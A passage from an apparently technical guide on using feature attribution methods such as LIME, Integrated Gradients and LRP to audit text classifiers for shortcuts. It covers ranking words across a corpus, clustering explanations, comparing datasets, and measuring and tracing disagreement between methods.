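Van der Linden and colleagues defined the average and the homogeneity-weighted version for LIME's numerical scores. They expected the square root to favour words such as "the" and "and", which collect many small scores. Their average assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, so it dilutes the importance of a word that matters a great deal for one class but has little effect in texts of other classes.

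The homogeneity weight fixes that problem but could hide some shortcuts that support more than one class. In the gas company's three-class model, "forwarded" supports both "leak" and "no supply". If its importance is split evenly between those two classes, and the words' entropies range from 0 to ln 3, the maximum for three classes, its weight is 1 − ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.37. The weighting would therefore cut the word's importance in the ranking by almost two thirds.

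The probabilistic score comes from a simple model of how a text arises. Every position that isn't an anchor gets a word drawn from a background distribution p. An anchor position gets a word from a second distribution, q, with probability α, and from the background with probability 1 − α, because Anchor sometimes marks irrelevant words. The values of q that make the observed texts most likely are

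q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻

where the sums run over all words. Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all other occurrences. Suppose the texts contain 2,000 anchors and 98,000 other words, and that "the" is an anchor in 100 of its 10,000 occurrences, "refund" in 40 of 50, and "brokne" in its only one.

| Word | Square root | Average | Probabilistic score |
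|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10.0 | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| refund | 6.3 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| brokne | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

"The" has 5% of the anchors but also 10% of the other occurrences, which is about what noise would produce. The probabilistic score therefore puts it last and "refund" first. (A score can be negative, so Mor and colleagues smooth the results into proper probabilities, which doesn't change the order.)

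To test the functions, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on two sets of tweets labelled by sentiment and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not, using only texts of up to 200 characters. For each class, they took each function's top 20 words and removed the first from every text, then the first two, and so on. They then averaged the fall in the probability of that class. The average did worse than the other three functions. Removing the words ranked highest by the probabilistic score caused the steepest initial fall, but the square root and the homogeneity-weighted version performed similarly overall.

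This seems to contradict van der Linden and colleagues, who, according to Mor and colleagues, found that the average worked best on two-class tasks. The two tests removed different sets of words, which could explain the disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words present in each text, so every text lost some words and a rare word counted fully wherever it occurred. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 words on the list for the whole corpus. Averaging had filled that list with words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", which most reviews don't contain, so removing them changed little. Mor and colleagues' test is more relevant to an auditor looking for cues that affect many texts.

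The choice between the probabilistic score and the square root is less clear, because the removal test hardly separated them. Mor and colleagues prefer the probabilistic score because its lists look more useful, which is a judgement of plausibility. For spam reviews of household goods, the square root's top ten included "and", "my" and "I", while the probabilistic list had "excellent", "wonderful" and "pleased". Still, an auditor shouldn't delete all function words. "Not" and "but" were the top two words for genuine toy reviews by both scores, and a model may well use them.

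They also wrote short sentences containing some of the top words and added each sentence to every text of the opposite class. For comparison, they replaced or dropped the word and repeated the test. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Added sentence | Fall with the top word | Fall with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| It is just a small (usual) item. | 60 | 8 |
| This store contained classic (board) games. | 52 | 0 |
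| I bought hand (no word) sanitizers. | 44 | 2 |
| People shouldn't fret over this crisis (situation). | 62 | 2 |

These are large effects for single words, and they show that an aggregated list can help an auditor find real weaknesses. But Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand, so the results don't show how often a word from the list would have such an effect.

Anchor's published code needed almost two days for 10,000 texts, and much of the paper is about making the aggregation faster, by up to 30 times. LRP scores all the words of a text in one backward pass, so it needs these speedups less. When Mor and colleagues let Anchor decide with less confidence about each occurrence, the calculation became faster and the final list usually improved. Random noise in single explanations, unlike systematic error, matters less when the auditor averages many of them, so for Integrated Gradients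 it may be better to use computation on more texts than on more steps per text.

Applying the probabilistic score to Integrated Gradients or LRP requires a rule for what counts as an anchor. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats every occurrence with a positive score for the class as an anchor, so a score of 0.01 counts as much as a score of 3. For signed scores, the frequency-adjusted mean is simpler and takes their size into account.

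### Separate lists for similar texts

A single word ranking for a whole corpus mixes texts in which the same word plays different roles. "Pressure" may indicate an emergency in an email about a leak but be irrelevant in one about a new boiler. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by aggregating scores within groups. Their classifier detects chatbots that pose as customers in conversations about hotels and travel. They split each message into dialogue acts, such as stating how many people are travelling, and ranked words separately for each combination of act and class. To explain a new message, they combined the rankings for the acts it contained.

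The grouped lists showed patterns that the overall list obscured. When stating their travel needs, chatbots tended to add questions such as "any recommendations?", while people mentioned "my wife" or "friends". Removing the top words from the grouped lists also lowered the predicted class's probability more than removing the top words from the overall list. This held on both datasets, for both classes and with two aggregation formulas (p < 0.05 in every case).

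Part of the advantage of grouped lists is automatic, because a list made from similar messages is more likely to contain words that occur in a given message, and removing a word has no effect on messages without it. The result shows that grouped lists describe individual messages better, but not that they find more shortcuts. Small groups also make the frequency problem worse, since each word occurs fewer times in each group.

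Havaldar and colleagues group the words instead of the texts. They add up the scores of all words in a topic, weighting each word by how strongly it belongs there:

score of topic t = Σ P(t | w) × score of word w

In a comparison of two models that predict five-star restaurant reviews, DistilRoBERTa gave more weight than GPT-2 to a topic about dining and less to one about negativity. Topics can combine many rare words that would never individually reach the top of a list. They can also hide a shortcut such as "forwarded", which would share a topic with "email", "sent" and "attached".

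### Clustering the explanations

Grouping by topic or dialogue act requires the auditor to choose the groups in advance. A clustering algorithm can instead sort the explanations themselves, so that texts end up together if the model appears to have labelled them for the same reason. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with LRP heat maps of images, in a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis:

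1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which groups maps according to how similar they are to one another.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues from the clustering, which indicates that some clusters are well separated.
5. Inspect images from those clusters.

An older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, recognised horses about as well as its competitors. Its relevance maps fell into four clusters. In one, relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it was on a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photo of a car changed the prediction to "horse".

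Clustering also revealed a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through a neural network's heat maps for all 20 classes in the dataset. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture, which was usually plain blue sky.

Texts are harder to compare than images because they have different lengths and the same word can appear anywhere. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, solved this by turning each text's scores into a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry is the token's most extreme score in the text. They kept only the five highest entries, set the rest to zero, scaled each list to the same vector length, and clustered the lists with k-means.

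They first tried this on a BERT sentiment classifier with planted shortcuts, in which two special tokens together determined the label. One cluster contained all 227 texts with the shortcut and no others. They then clustered 2,500 film reviews from IMDB that another BERT model had labelled negative. The top tokens in one of the five clusters were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These tokens came from reviews that state a rating, such as "3/10", so the model could predict the label without using the rest of the review.

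Such a rating appeared in 98% of the reviews in that cluster, but the cluster held only half of the sample's 245 rated reviews. Most of the other rated reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens, so either the model relied less on the rating in those reviews or the attribution method missed it. Clusters based on the words alone, or on the model's final [CLS] vector, failed to separate the rated reviews, with a precision of at most 16%.

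The scores behind these results were gradient norms. Integrated Gradients did poorly on the same reviews. An auditor who finds no interesting clusters with one method should therefore try another before concluding that there are none.

### What a ranking can reveal

A ranking is best at finding single words that push the output the same way in many texts. Ebert and colleagues tested this on a BERT classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They took the ten tokens with the highest average scores in toxic training comments and inserted them one at a time into 10,000 harmless ones. The probability of "toxic" rose by 41 percentage points on average. Ten words chosen for how well they predict the label in the data raised it by 31 points, and a published list of identity terms raised it by only 6. Masking the same words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34, 22 and 12 points,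 respectively. The attribution scores therefore picked words with larger effects than the label statistics did, though the statistics alone did fairly well.

Separate lists for each class can also reveal an asymmetry. In Mor and colleagues' toy reviews, the top words for spam were "great", "love" and "fun", while those for genuine reviews included "broke", "small" and "waste". The classifier seems to treat praise as a sign of spam, so it might mislabel a genuine review from a customer who really likes a toy.

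Odd tokens are often the most useful finds because nobody would have thought to test them. In the Wikipedia data, Ebert and colleagues noticed a dense cluster of harmless comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These program-generated comments made up more than 1% of the test set, so they slightly inflated the measured accuracy. The model also labelled "fine with me . ck" as toxic. The most similar explanations in the training data came from comments with disguised swear words, which the tokenizer had split so that "ck" became its own token.

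### What a ranking misses

A list of average word scores can't show patterns that involve more than one word. If a model reacts to "gas" only when "smell" follows it, both words get moderate averages, and the list doesn't show that they must appear in that order. It also hides the effect of negation unless the auditor splits each word's occurrences by context. Saving the position of each occurrence helps with one simple case, where a word's score depends on where it appears. If "forwarded" scores 1.8 at the start of an email and 0.1 elsewhere, a single average hides that difference.

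Averaging word scores can hide shortcuts that depend on the relation between two texts. For example, a model trained on MNLI may predict that the second sentence follows from the first because they share many words. Any word can be shared, so "doctor" might score high when it appears in both sentences and near zero when it appears in only one. Its average depends mostly on how often each case occurs, and the ranking has no entry for overlap itself. Later tests measure the effect of overlap directly by editing the sentences.

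Length and formatting also have no scores of their own. If a classifier treats short emails as urgent, the effect has to appear in the scores of whatever words those emails contain, or of the special tokens the auditor left out of the list. Such cues are common in some datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava found that nine of the ten strongest patterns in one part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers involved length, formatting or other features that are not single words.

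Averages also hide effects confined to small groups. Suppose "boiler" scores 2.0 in ten emails from one landlord and 0 in 490 others. Its mean is 0.04, although it may decide the label for all of that landlord's tenants. Okeson and colleagues suggest ranking features by several statistics, including the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The range for "boiler" is 2.0, which moves it up the list. Because the range depends on only two extreme values, it is useful for choosing which emails to read but is poor evidence on its own. When Okeson and colleagues showed four such rankings to seven developers, the developers became less confident that they understood the model, and their lower confidence was probably more accurate. They also worried about how long it would take to compare the rankings.

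A word that is missing from a text gets no score in it, even if the classifier relies on its absence. For example, emails that the telephone desk forwards might lack a greeting, and the classifier might use the absence of "dear" as a sign of urgency. The only trace would be a negative score for "dear" in routine emails, which an auditor who looks only at the top words for "urgent" won't see.

Finally, a high average doesn't show whether the model should use the word. "Smell" and "forwarded" can have identical statistics, and an auditor has to know the task to tell that "smell" is evidence of a leak and "forwarded" is an accident of how the company collected its emails.

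### Comparing datasets to find shortcuts

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to automate the judgement of whether a word is a real cue or a shortcut. They reasoned that a real cue should matter in every dataset for the same task, while a shortcut should matter in only one. For example, "great" is useful in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" is useful only for films.

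The first step ranks the words by their importance to the model. Wang and colleagues mostly used attention weights for this and tried Integrated Gradients in a side experiment. They average a word's weights over a dataset, divide by the total for all words to get I, and penalise rare words:

importance = log I − λ / log(1 + c)

Here c is the number of occurrences and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms and λ = 4, "refund" (−1.0) again ranks first among the three words from the complaints example, but "the" (−5.0) now ranks just above the typo "brokne" (−5.4). These scores omit a constant shared by all three words. The results depend on λ more than one would like, as the top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 had an overlap of only 0.56.

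The second step runs the same model on another dataset, rescales each dataset's importance scores to between 0 and 1, and subtracts one set from the other. Words that are important in the first dataset but unimportant in the second become suspects. Some of these are legitimate words specific to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, so the third step replaces each suspect with synonyms and measures the model's accuracy again. If the accuracy barely changes, the word is dropped from the list. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

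To evaluate the lists, Wang and colleagues asked three people whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. They counted a word as a true shortcut if it didn't. The table shows the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
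| Amazon (kitchen goods) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing datasets helped only a little for the film reviews, where most of the gain came from the synonyms. Using Integrated Gradients instead of attention raised the final figures slightly, to 0.34 for SST-2 and 0.60 for Yelp.

These numbers measure whether people consider a word irrelevant to the task, not whether the model relies on it. "Utensils" counts as a true shortcut in the kitchen reviews because it expresses no sentiment, even if it ranks high only because of the attention weights. If the model relied heavily on the listed words, masking them during training should have made it noticeably more accurate on other kinds of review, but its accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 percentage points.

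In a separate experiment with a clearer answer to check against, Wang and colleagues used short biographies of surgeons and physicians in which earlier researchers had exaggerated the link between gender and occupation. Six of the top ten words were on a list, prepared in advance, of 12 gendered words such as "she" and "ms.", and nine of the 12 were in the top 50.

Comparing datasets requires a second dataset where the shortcut is absent or useless. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when both datasets were made the same way, because annotators who follow the same instructions leave the same patterns. The gas company would have this problem if it borrowed emails from another supplier whose telephone desk also forwards emergencies. "Forwarded" would be important in both sets, so the method would classify it as a real cue.

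Emails from after the change of phone system would be a better second dataset. "Forwarded" no longer occurs in them, so it would be flagged as a possible shortcut, along with seasonal words such as "frozen" if the new emails date from summer. The synonym step should then distinguish the shortcut from the legitimate seasonal words, but it can make two kinds of error. Like DBSA, which also relies on synonyms, it misses the shortcut if the classifier treats "relayed" like "forwarded". It can also mistake "frozen" for a shortcut if the classifier has rarely seen "iced", because replacing one with the other may then lower the accuracy.

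## Where attribution methods disagree

An auditor who ranks a classifier's words with Integrated Gradients and then with LRP will usually get two different lists. Part of the difference may come from numerical error or scale. The rest arises because the methods measure different things, as can be seen even in a model that only multiplies two numbers.

### Six methods on one product

Suppose a model outputs a × v, with a = 2 and v = 3, so its output is 6. In a transformer, a could be an attention weight and v a number from a value vector. (Real attention weights never exceed 1, but whole numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

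| Method | a | v | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3 | 2 | rise in the output per extra unit of one factor |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | rise for a tiny percentage increase in one factor, scaled up to 100% |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | share of the rise from 0 to 6 while both factors grow together |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 6 | what the value contributes, taking the attention weight as given |
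| AttnLRP | 3 | 3 | half the output for each factor, by rule |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | fall in the output when one factor becomes zero |

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP and leave-one-out all give the two factors equal scores. The methods differ only in the scale of those scores, and dividing each pair by its sum always gives each factor one half.

Raw gradients and CP-LRP rank the attention weight a and the value v differently from the other four methods. Raw gradients favour a because an extra unit of a adds 3 to the output, while an extra unit of v adds only 2. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to a. If "forwarded" sets the attention weight and "gas" supplies the value, raw gradients rank "forwarded" first, CP-LRP ranks "gas" first, and the other four methods produce a tie.

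The tie depends on the baseline. If both factors have a baseline of 1 instead of 0, Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 3, which sum to 5, the product's rise from 1 to 6. Leave-one-out gives 3 and 4 when each factor is replaced in turn with 1. With a third factor, the methods disagree even when the baseline is zero. For 2 × 3 × 4, Integrated Gradients gives every factor 8, while AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, as shown in the section on LRP.

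Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general explanation for such differences. They show that eight methods, including raw gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and a form of leave-one-out, all approximate the original model with a linear one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use to compare the two models and in how they measure the mismatch. Raw gradients use inputs extremely close to the actual one, Integrated Gradients uses copies of the input scaled down towards zero, and LIME uses inputs with whole features switched on or off.

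Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation matches the model on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear function. That distance is zero for a linear model, so one explanation can be accurate on every set. Because a transformer isn't linear, asking which method is best makes sense only after the auditor has decided which changes to the text matter. LRP is not among the eight methods, so this account does not identify a set of altered inputs for its scores.

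### How to measure disagreement

Suppose one method's top three words for an email are "forwarded", "gas" and "smell", all with positive scores. Another method's top three are "gas" (positive), "forwarded" (negative) and "boiler" (positive). Three kinds of measure are common:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring words that both lists contain. Here k is 3 and the overlap is 2/3.
- Sign agreement is the share of the k words that both lists contain with the same sign. Only "gas" qualifies, so it is 1/3.
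- Rank correlation compares the order of all the words in the text. Kendall's τ takes every pair of words, subtracts the number of pairs that the methods order differently from the number they order the same way, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Rank correlation over all tokens can exaggerate disagreement about the few that matter. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the top two words in a 50-word email and order the other 48 at random. Only 97 of the 1,225 word pairs include a top word. The other 1,128 cancel out on average, so the expected τ is 97/1,225, or about 0.08, which an auditor who saw nothing else would take to mean that the methods had almost nothing in common.

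Top-k overlap ignores the order of the unimportant words but depends on k. Two random lists of 5 words from a 50-word email share 10% of their words on average, and two random lists of 25 share half. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that agreement between most pairs of methods rose with k. They proposed a "dynamic k", which selects every token whose score is above the average for the text and higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, used overlap to compare one method's scores on retrained copies of a model.

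Another option is rank-biased overlap, which computes how much two rankings overlap in their first word, first two words, first three and so on, giving less weight to each further depth. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) uses it with weights that shrink by 5% at each step. The paper compares attribution rankings with GPT-4.1's ranking of the important words, so its results measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The same formula can compare two attribution methods.

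Any agreement score should be reported with its chance level. *Pairwise rank agreement*, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order, averages 0.5 for random rankings. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports 0.54 between LIME and attention weights on a news summarization dataset, which is barely above chance.

### Early measurements

The best-known measurements of disagreement date from 2021 and 2022. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five attribution methods on DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They fine-tuned three copies of each model on five datasets and explained 500 test examples per dataset. The methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Grad-SHAP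 and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, the first building on Integrated Gradients and the second on DeepLIFT.

The mean τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Pair of methods | SST-2, BiLSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | MNLI, BiLSTM | MNLI, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
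| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, includes a film-review sentence for which Kendall's τ averaged 0.01 over all pairs of methods. Yet nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", and the heat maps looked similar. τ was low because the methods ranked the unimportant words differently.

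This probably doesn't explain the lowest values in the table. If two methods agreed on the top word of every 20-word sentence and ordered the rest at random, τ would average 0.10. The τ of 0.05 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SST-2 is lower, which suggests that they often disagreed about the most important word as well.

Neely and colleagues criticised what they call "agreement as evaluation", the practice of defending a new method by showing that it correlates with an established one. They object that nobody has shown a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no fact about which word matters more. The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of each method, while the 2022 paper also recommends having people check whether explanations match their intuition. The earlier advice is better for an audit, because checking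 against intuition favours methods that hide shortcuts.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most counted it as disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none counted different values as disagreement, and 24 thought that values from different methods were not comparable.

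Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and applied them to six methods. Their text model was an LSTM that sorted news into four topics, so the figures don't describe transformers. With k = 11, top-k overlap reached 0.61 between raw gradients and gradient times input. Rank agreement, which counts a word only if it has the same position in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is so strict that inserting one new word at the top of a list reduces agreement with the original to zero, even though the two lists still share 10 of 11 words.

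They also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. Common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, or that its explanation matched the participant's intuition. Of 14 people, 12 (86%, the study's headline figure) either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way of resolving disagreements in their own work.

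### Does grouping words into phrases help?

Two methods can pick different words from the same phrase. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares six methods on a DistilBERT classifier for sentence pairs. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", raw gradients put the noun among the top four tokens 99% of the time. In about half of those cases, gradient times input picked "the".

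Kamp and colleagues therefore split the sentences into short phrases with a parser and counted a phrase as chosen if a method selected any token in it. They scored an item 1 if both methods chose it and ½ if only one did, then averaged these scores. The result runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. Mean agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. They estimated chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement above chance rose from 0.07 to 0.12.

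That gain may be an artefact of the chance levels, which assume four selected tokens per text. The measured figures used dynamic k, which selected about seven tokens for some methods. Kamp and colleagues also report a baseline that shuffles each method's scores before applying dynamic k. Averaged over the six methods, agreement under this baseline is about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Measured agreement is only about 0.03 higher in both cases.

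Grouping words into phrases can make a list of attributions easier to read, but an auditor looking for shortcuts should keep the word scores. In "forwarded message", one method may highlight "forwarded" and another "message". Counting this as agreement would hide a disagreement the audit has to settle, about which word the model relies on.

### Preferences for positions and word types

A method may also favour certain positions or kinds of word regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by fine-tuning models on artificial texts with random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. Each text was 20 tokens long, and there were three sets, each with 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. One set mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put 20 different punctuation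 marks in random order.

Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same family, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. They then applied six attribution methods and recorded only the highest-scoring token in each test text. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions should come first equally often, and so should each punctuation mark in the third set. The table shows how uneven the choices in that set were, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1.

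| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Raw gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients, without the final multiplication | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

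Raw gradients had the strongest position bias in most settings. In the test with full stops and commas, their position bias reached 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first token. Integrated Gradients without the multiplication selected positions more evenly on ModernBERT in the same test, but favoured full stops over commas.

Across all three sets, ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the lower bias towards token types in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, though two models are too few to establish one. The preferences also varied with the random seed by more than chance would produce, so Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the method, the model and the seed together.

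A model trained on random labels might still depend on the first token, so part of the measured bias could accurately describe the arbitrary function it learned. But methods differ on the same model, so the model can't be the only source of the bias. Scores on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two common faithfulness tests, were close to zero for every method and didn't distinguish raw gradients from the other methods.

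Kamp and colleagues then used a task the models could learn, recognising whether a text describes causes and effects. They joined sentences in groups of three, in which either all three expressed a causal relation or none did, and included all six orders of every group. This gave 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. Both models scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Every sentence appeared equally often in first, middle and last place, so the top token should come from each place a third of the time.

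With BERT, the methods tended to assign more importance to the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. ModernBERT's results were more even overall, but the bias for causal texts ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP.

The chosen words also differed. With BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce", "increases" and "weaken". With ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients picked a mixture of verbs such as "made" and "developed", punctuation, determiners, and topic words such as "climate" and "regime". Both the model and the method changed, so either or both could explain the difference. An auditor who saw "climate" among the words picked for ModernBERT couldn't tell from the scores whether the model used the topic as a shortcut or the method tended to pick such words.

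Averaging over more texts doesn't remove a systematic error. Suppose a method adds 0.3 to the score of the first word in each email, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the first word is irrelevant, its score should be 0, but its mean score over 100 emails will have a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Over 10,000 emails, the interval shrinks to about 0.28 to 0.32, which makes the auditor more certain of a wrong score.

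"Forwarded" always begins the email, so this kind of bias would raise its attribution score. The test used for attention sinks, putting a neutral word before it, would also check for this bias.

### Does disagreement discredit attribution?

Methods that contradict one another can't all be right, which might suggest that attribution scores are worthless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports a version of this worry with a theoretical analysis of how much a user learns about a model from an explanation. It concludes that common methods are uninformative unless the user can assume something about the model, such as that it is simple or robust. An auditor usually can't prove that a transformer is either.

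The usual reply is that the methods compute different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods share the same reference, path and way of removing features. Nguyen similarly concludes that researchers should evaluate a method together with the setting in which they use it. The product example supports the usual reply, because the scores 3 and 2 contradict 0 and 6 only if both pairs are meant to measure "importance" in the same sense.

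But the reply doesn't apply to every disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, yet their τ for DistilBERT on SST-2 was 0.04, so at least one of them must be a poor approximation there. Sarpong and Commey note that a known equivalence between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients depends on the type of network and doesn't automatically extend to transformers. That may be why the methods built on them agreed much better on the BiLSTM.

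Sarpong and Commey's principle is also too strict, because when two methods differ in a known way, their disagreement can reveal something about the model. For example, if AttnLRP ranks "forwarded" high and CP-LRP doesn't, the word may influence the output by changing where the model attends.

Disagreement between attribution methods discredits a claim such as "this is the model's most important word" when nobody has defined "important". It doesn't discredit narrower claims that the auditor can check, such as "deleting this word lowers the urgent score by 1.8".

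### Is agreement evidence of truth?

In their study of phrases, Kamp and colleagues argue that a finding is more likely to be correct when different methods confirm it, so methods that agree with the majority are more likely to be faithful than outliers. They speculate that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication were among the less faithful methods they tested, because both agreed with the others no better than shuffled scores did.

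Agreement between methods supports an attribution only if their errors are independent. Grad-SHAP agrees with Integrated Gradients because it builds on that method. LIME and Partition SHAP, which had the highest agreement in the phrase study, both work by altering the text and recording the output. In the product example, four of six methods give the factors equal scores, but an auditor who wants to know which token supplied the information should use CP-LRP, one of the other two. Methods can also agree because they all miss the same shortcut, as methods that remove one word at a time do when the shortcut involves redundant words such as "forwarded" and "fwd".

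In the random-label experiment, Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest token-type bias in four of the six. The causal task gave similar results. These findings seem to favour methods that agree with the majority, but the pattern partly follows from how disagreement and bias are measured. If five methods choose positions evenly and one prefers the first token, that one is farthest both from the others and from an even spread. The outlier would instead be the least biased method if the other five shared the preference for the first token.

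Comparing the two studies also shows that agreement among methods can be poor evidence of their reliability. Raw gradients were among the methods that agreed relatively well in the phrase study, but they had the strongest position bias on the random labels. Integrated Gradients without the multiplication was an outlier in the phrase study, yet it was one of the methods least biased by position on the random labels.

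Developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. High agreement on such a model would partly reflect the training objective, so an auditor couldn't count it as independent confirmation.

Agreement between methods is most useful for deciding what to test first. If "forwarded" ranks high under AttnLRP, which uses no baseline, and under Integrated Gradients with two different baselines, a poor baseline is unlikely to explain the ranking. The ranking could still reflect a bias toward the first position, which all of these methods could share.

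### Tracing a disagreement

Suppose Integrated Gradients ranks "forwarded" first in an email with a score of 2.4, and CP-LRP ranks it fourteenth with 0.1. The auditor can narrow down the cause as follows:

1. **Same output.** Check that both programs loaded the same fine-tuned model, split the text into the same tokens and explained the same number, such as the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit. One program may have explained a probability by default.
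2. **Same units.** Add the scores within each word with their signs, treat special tokens alike, and compare ranks or shares of the total absolute score. A difference of scale disappears at this step.
3. **Same baseline.** Recompute Integrated Gradients with another baseline. If "forwarded" drops down the list, the choice of baseline explains at least part of the disagreement. When comparing with leave-one-out scores, replace the word with the same token that serves as the baseline.
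4. **Enough precision.** Double the number of steps for Integrated Gradients, and confirm that the model modified for LRP still produces the original logits. Sarpong and Commey recommend treating a disagreement as substantive only after checks like these.
5. **One change at a time.** Compute AttnLRP, which is closer to CP-LRP than Integrated Gradients is. If it gives "forwarded" a high score, the likely cause is the treatment of attention.
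6. **Intervention.** Delete "forwarded" from a few dozen emails and record the change in the explained output. Then delete any words that could replace it, such as "fwd", and measure again.

If deleting "forwarded" lowers the output by about 2 on average, the word matters and CP-LRP failed to detect its effect. If the output barely changes even after the possible substitutes are also deleted, the high score from Integrated Gradients doesn't reflect the effect of removing the word. Either result settles the claim about "forwarded" in those emails, but the other method could be more accurate for a different word.

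## Testing attribution methods where the answer is known

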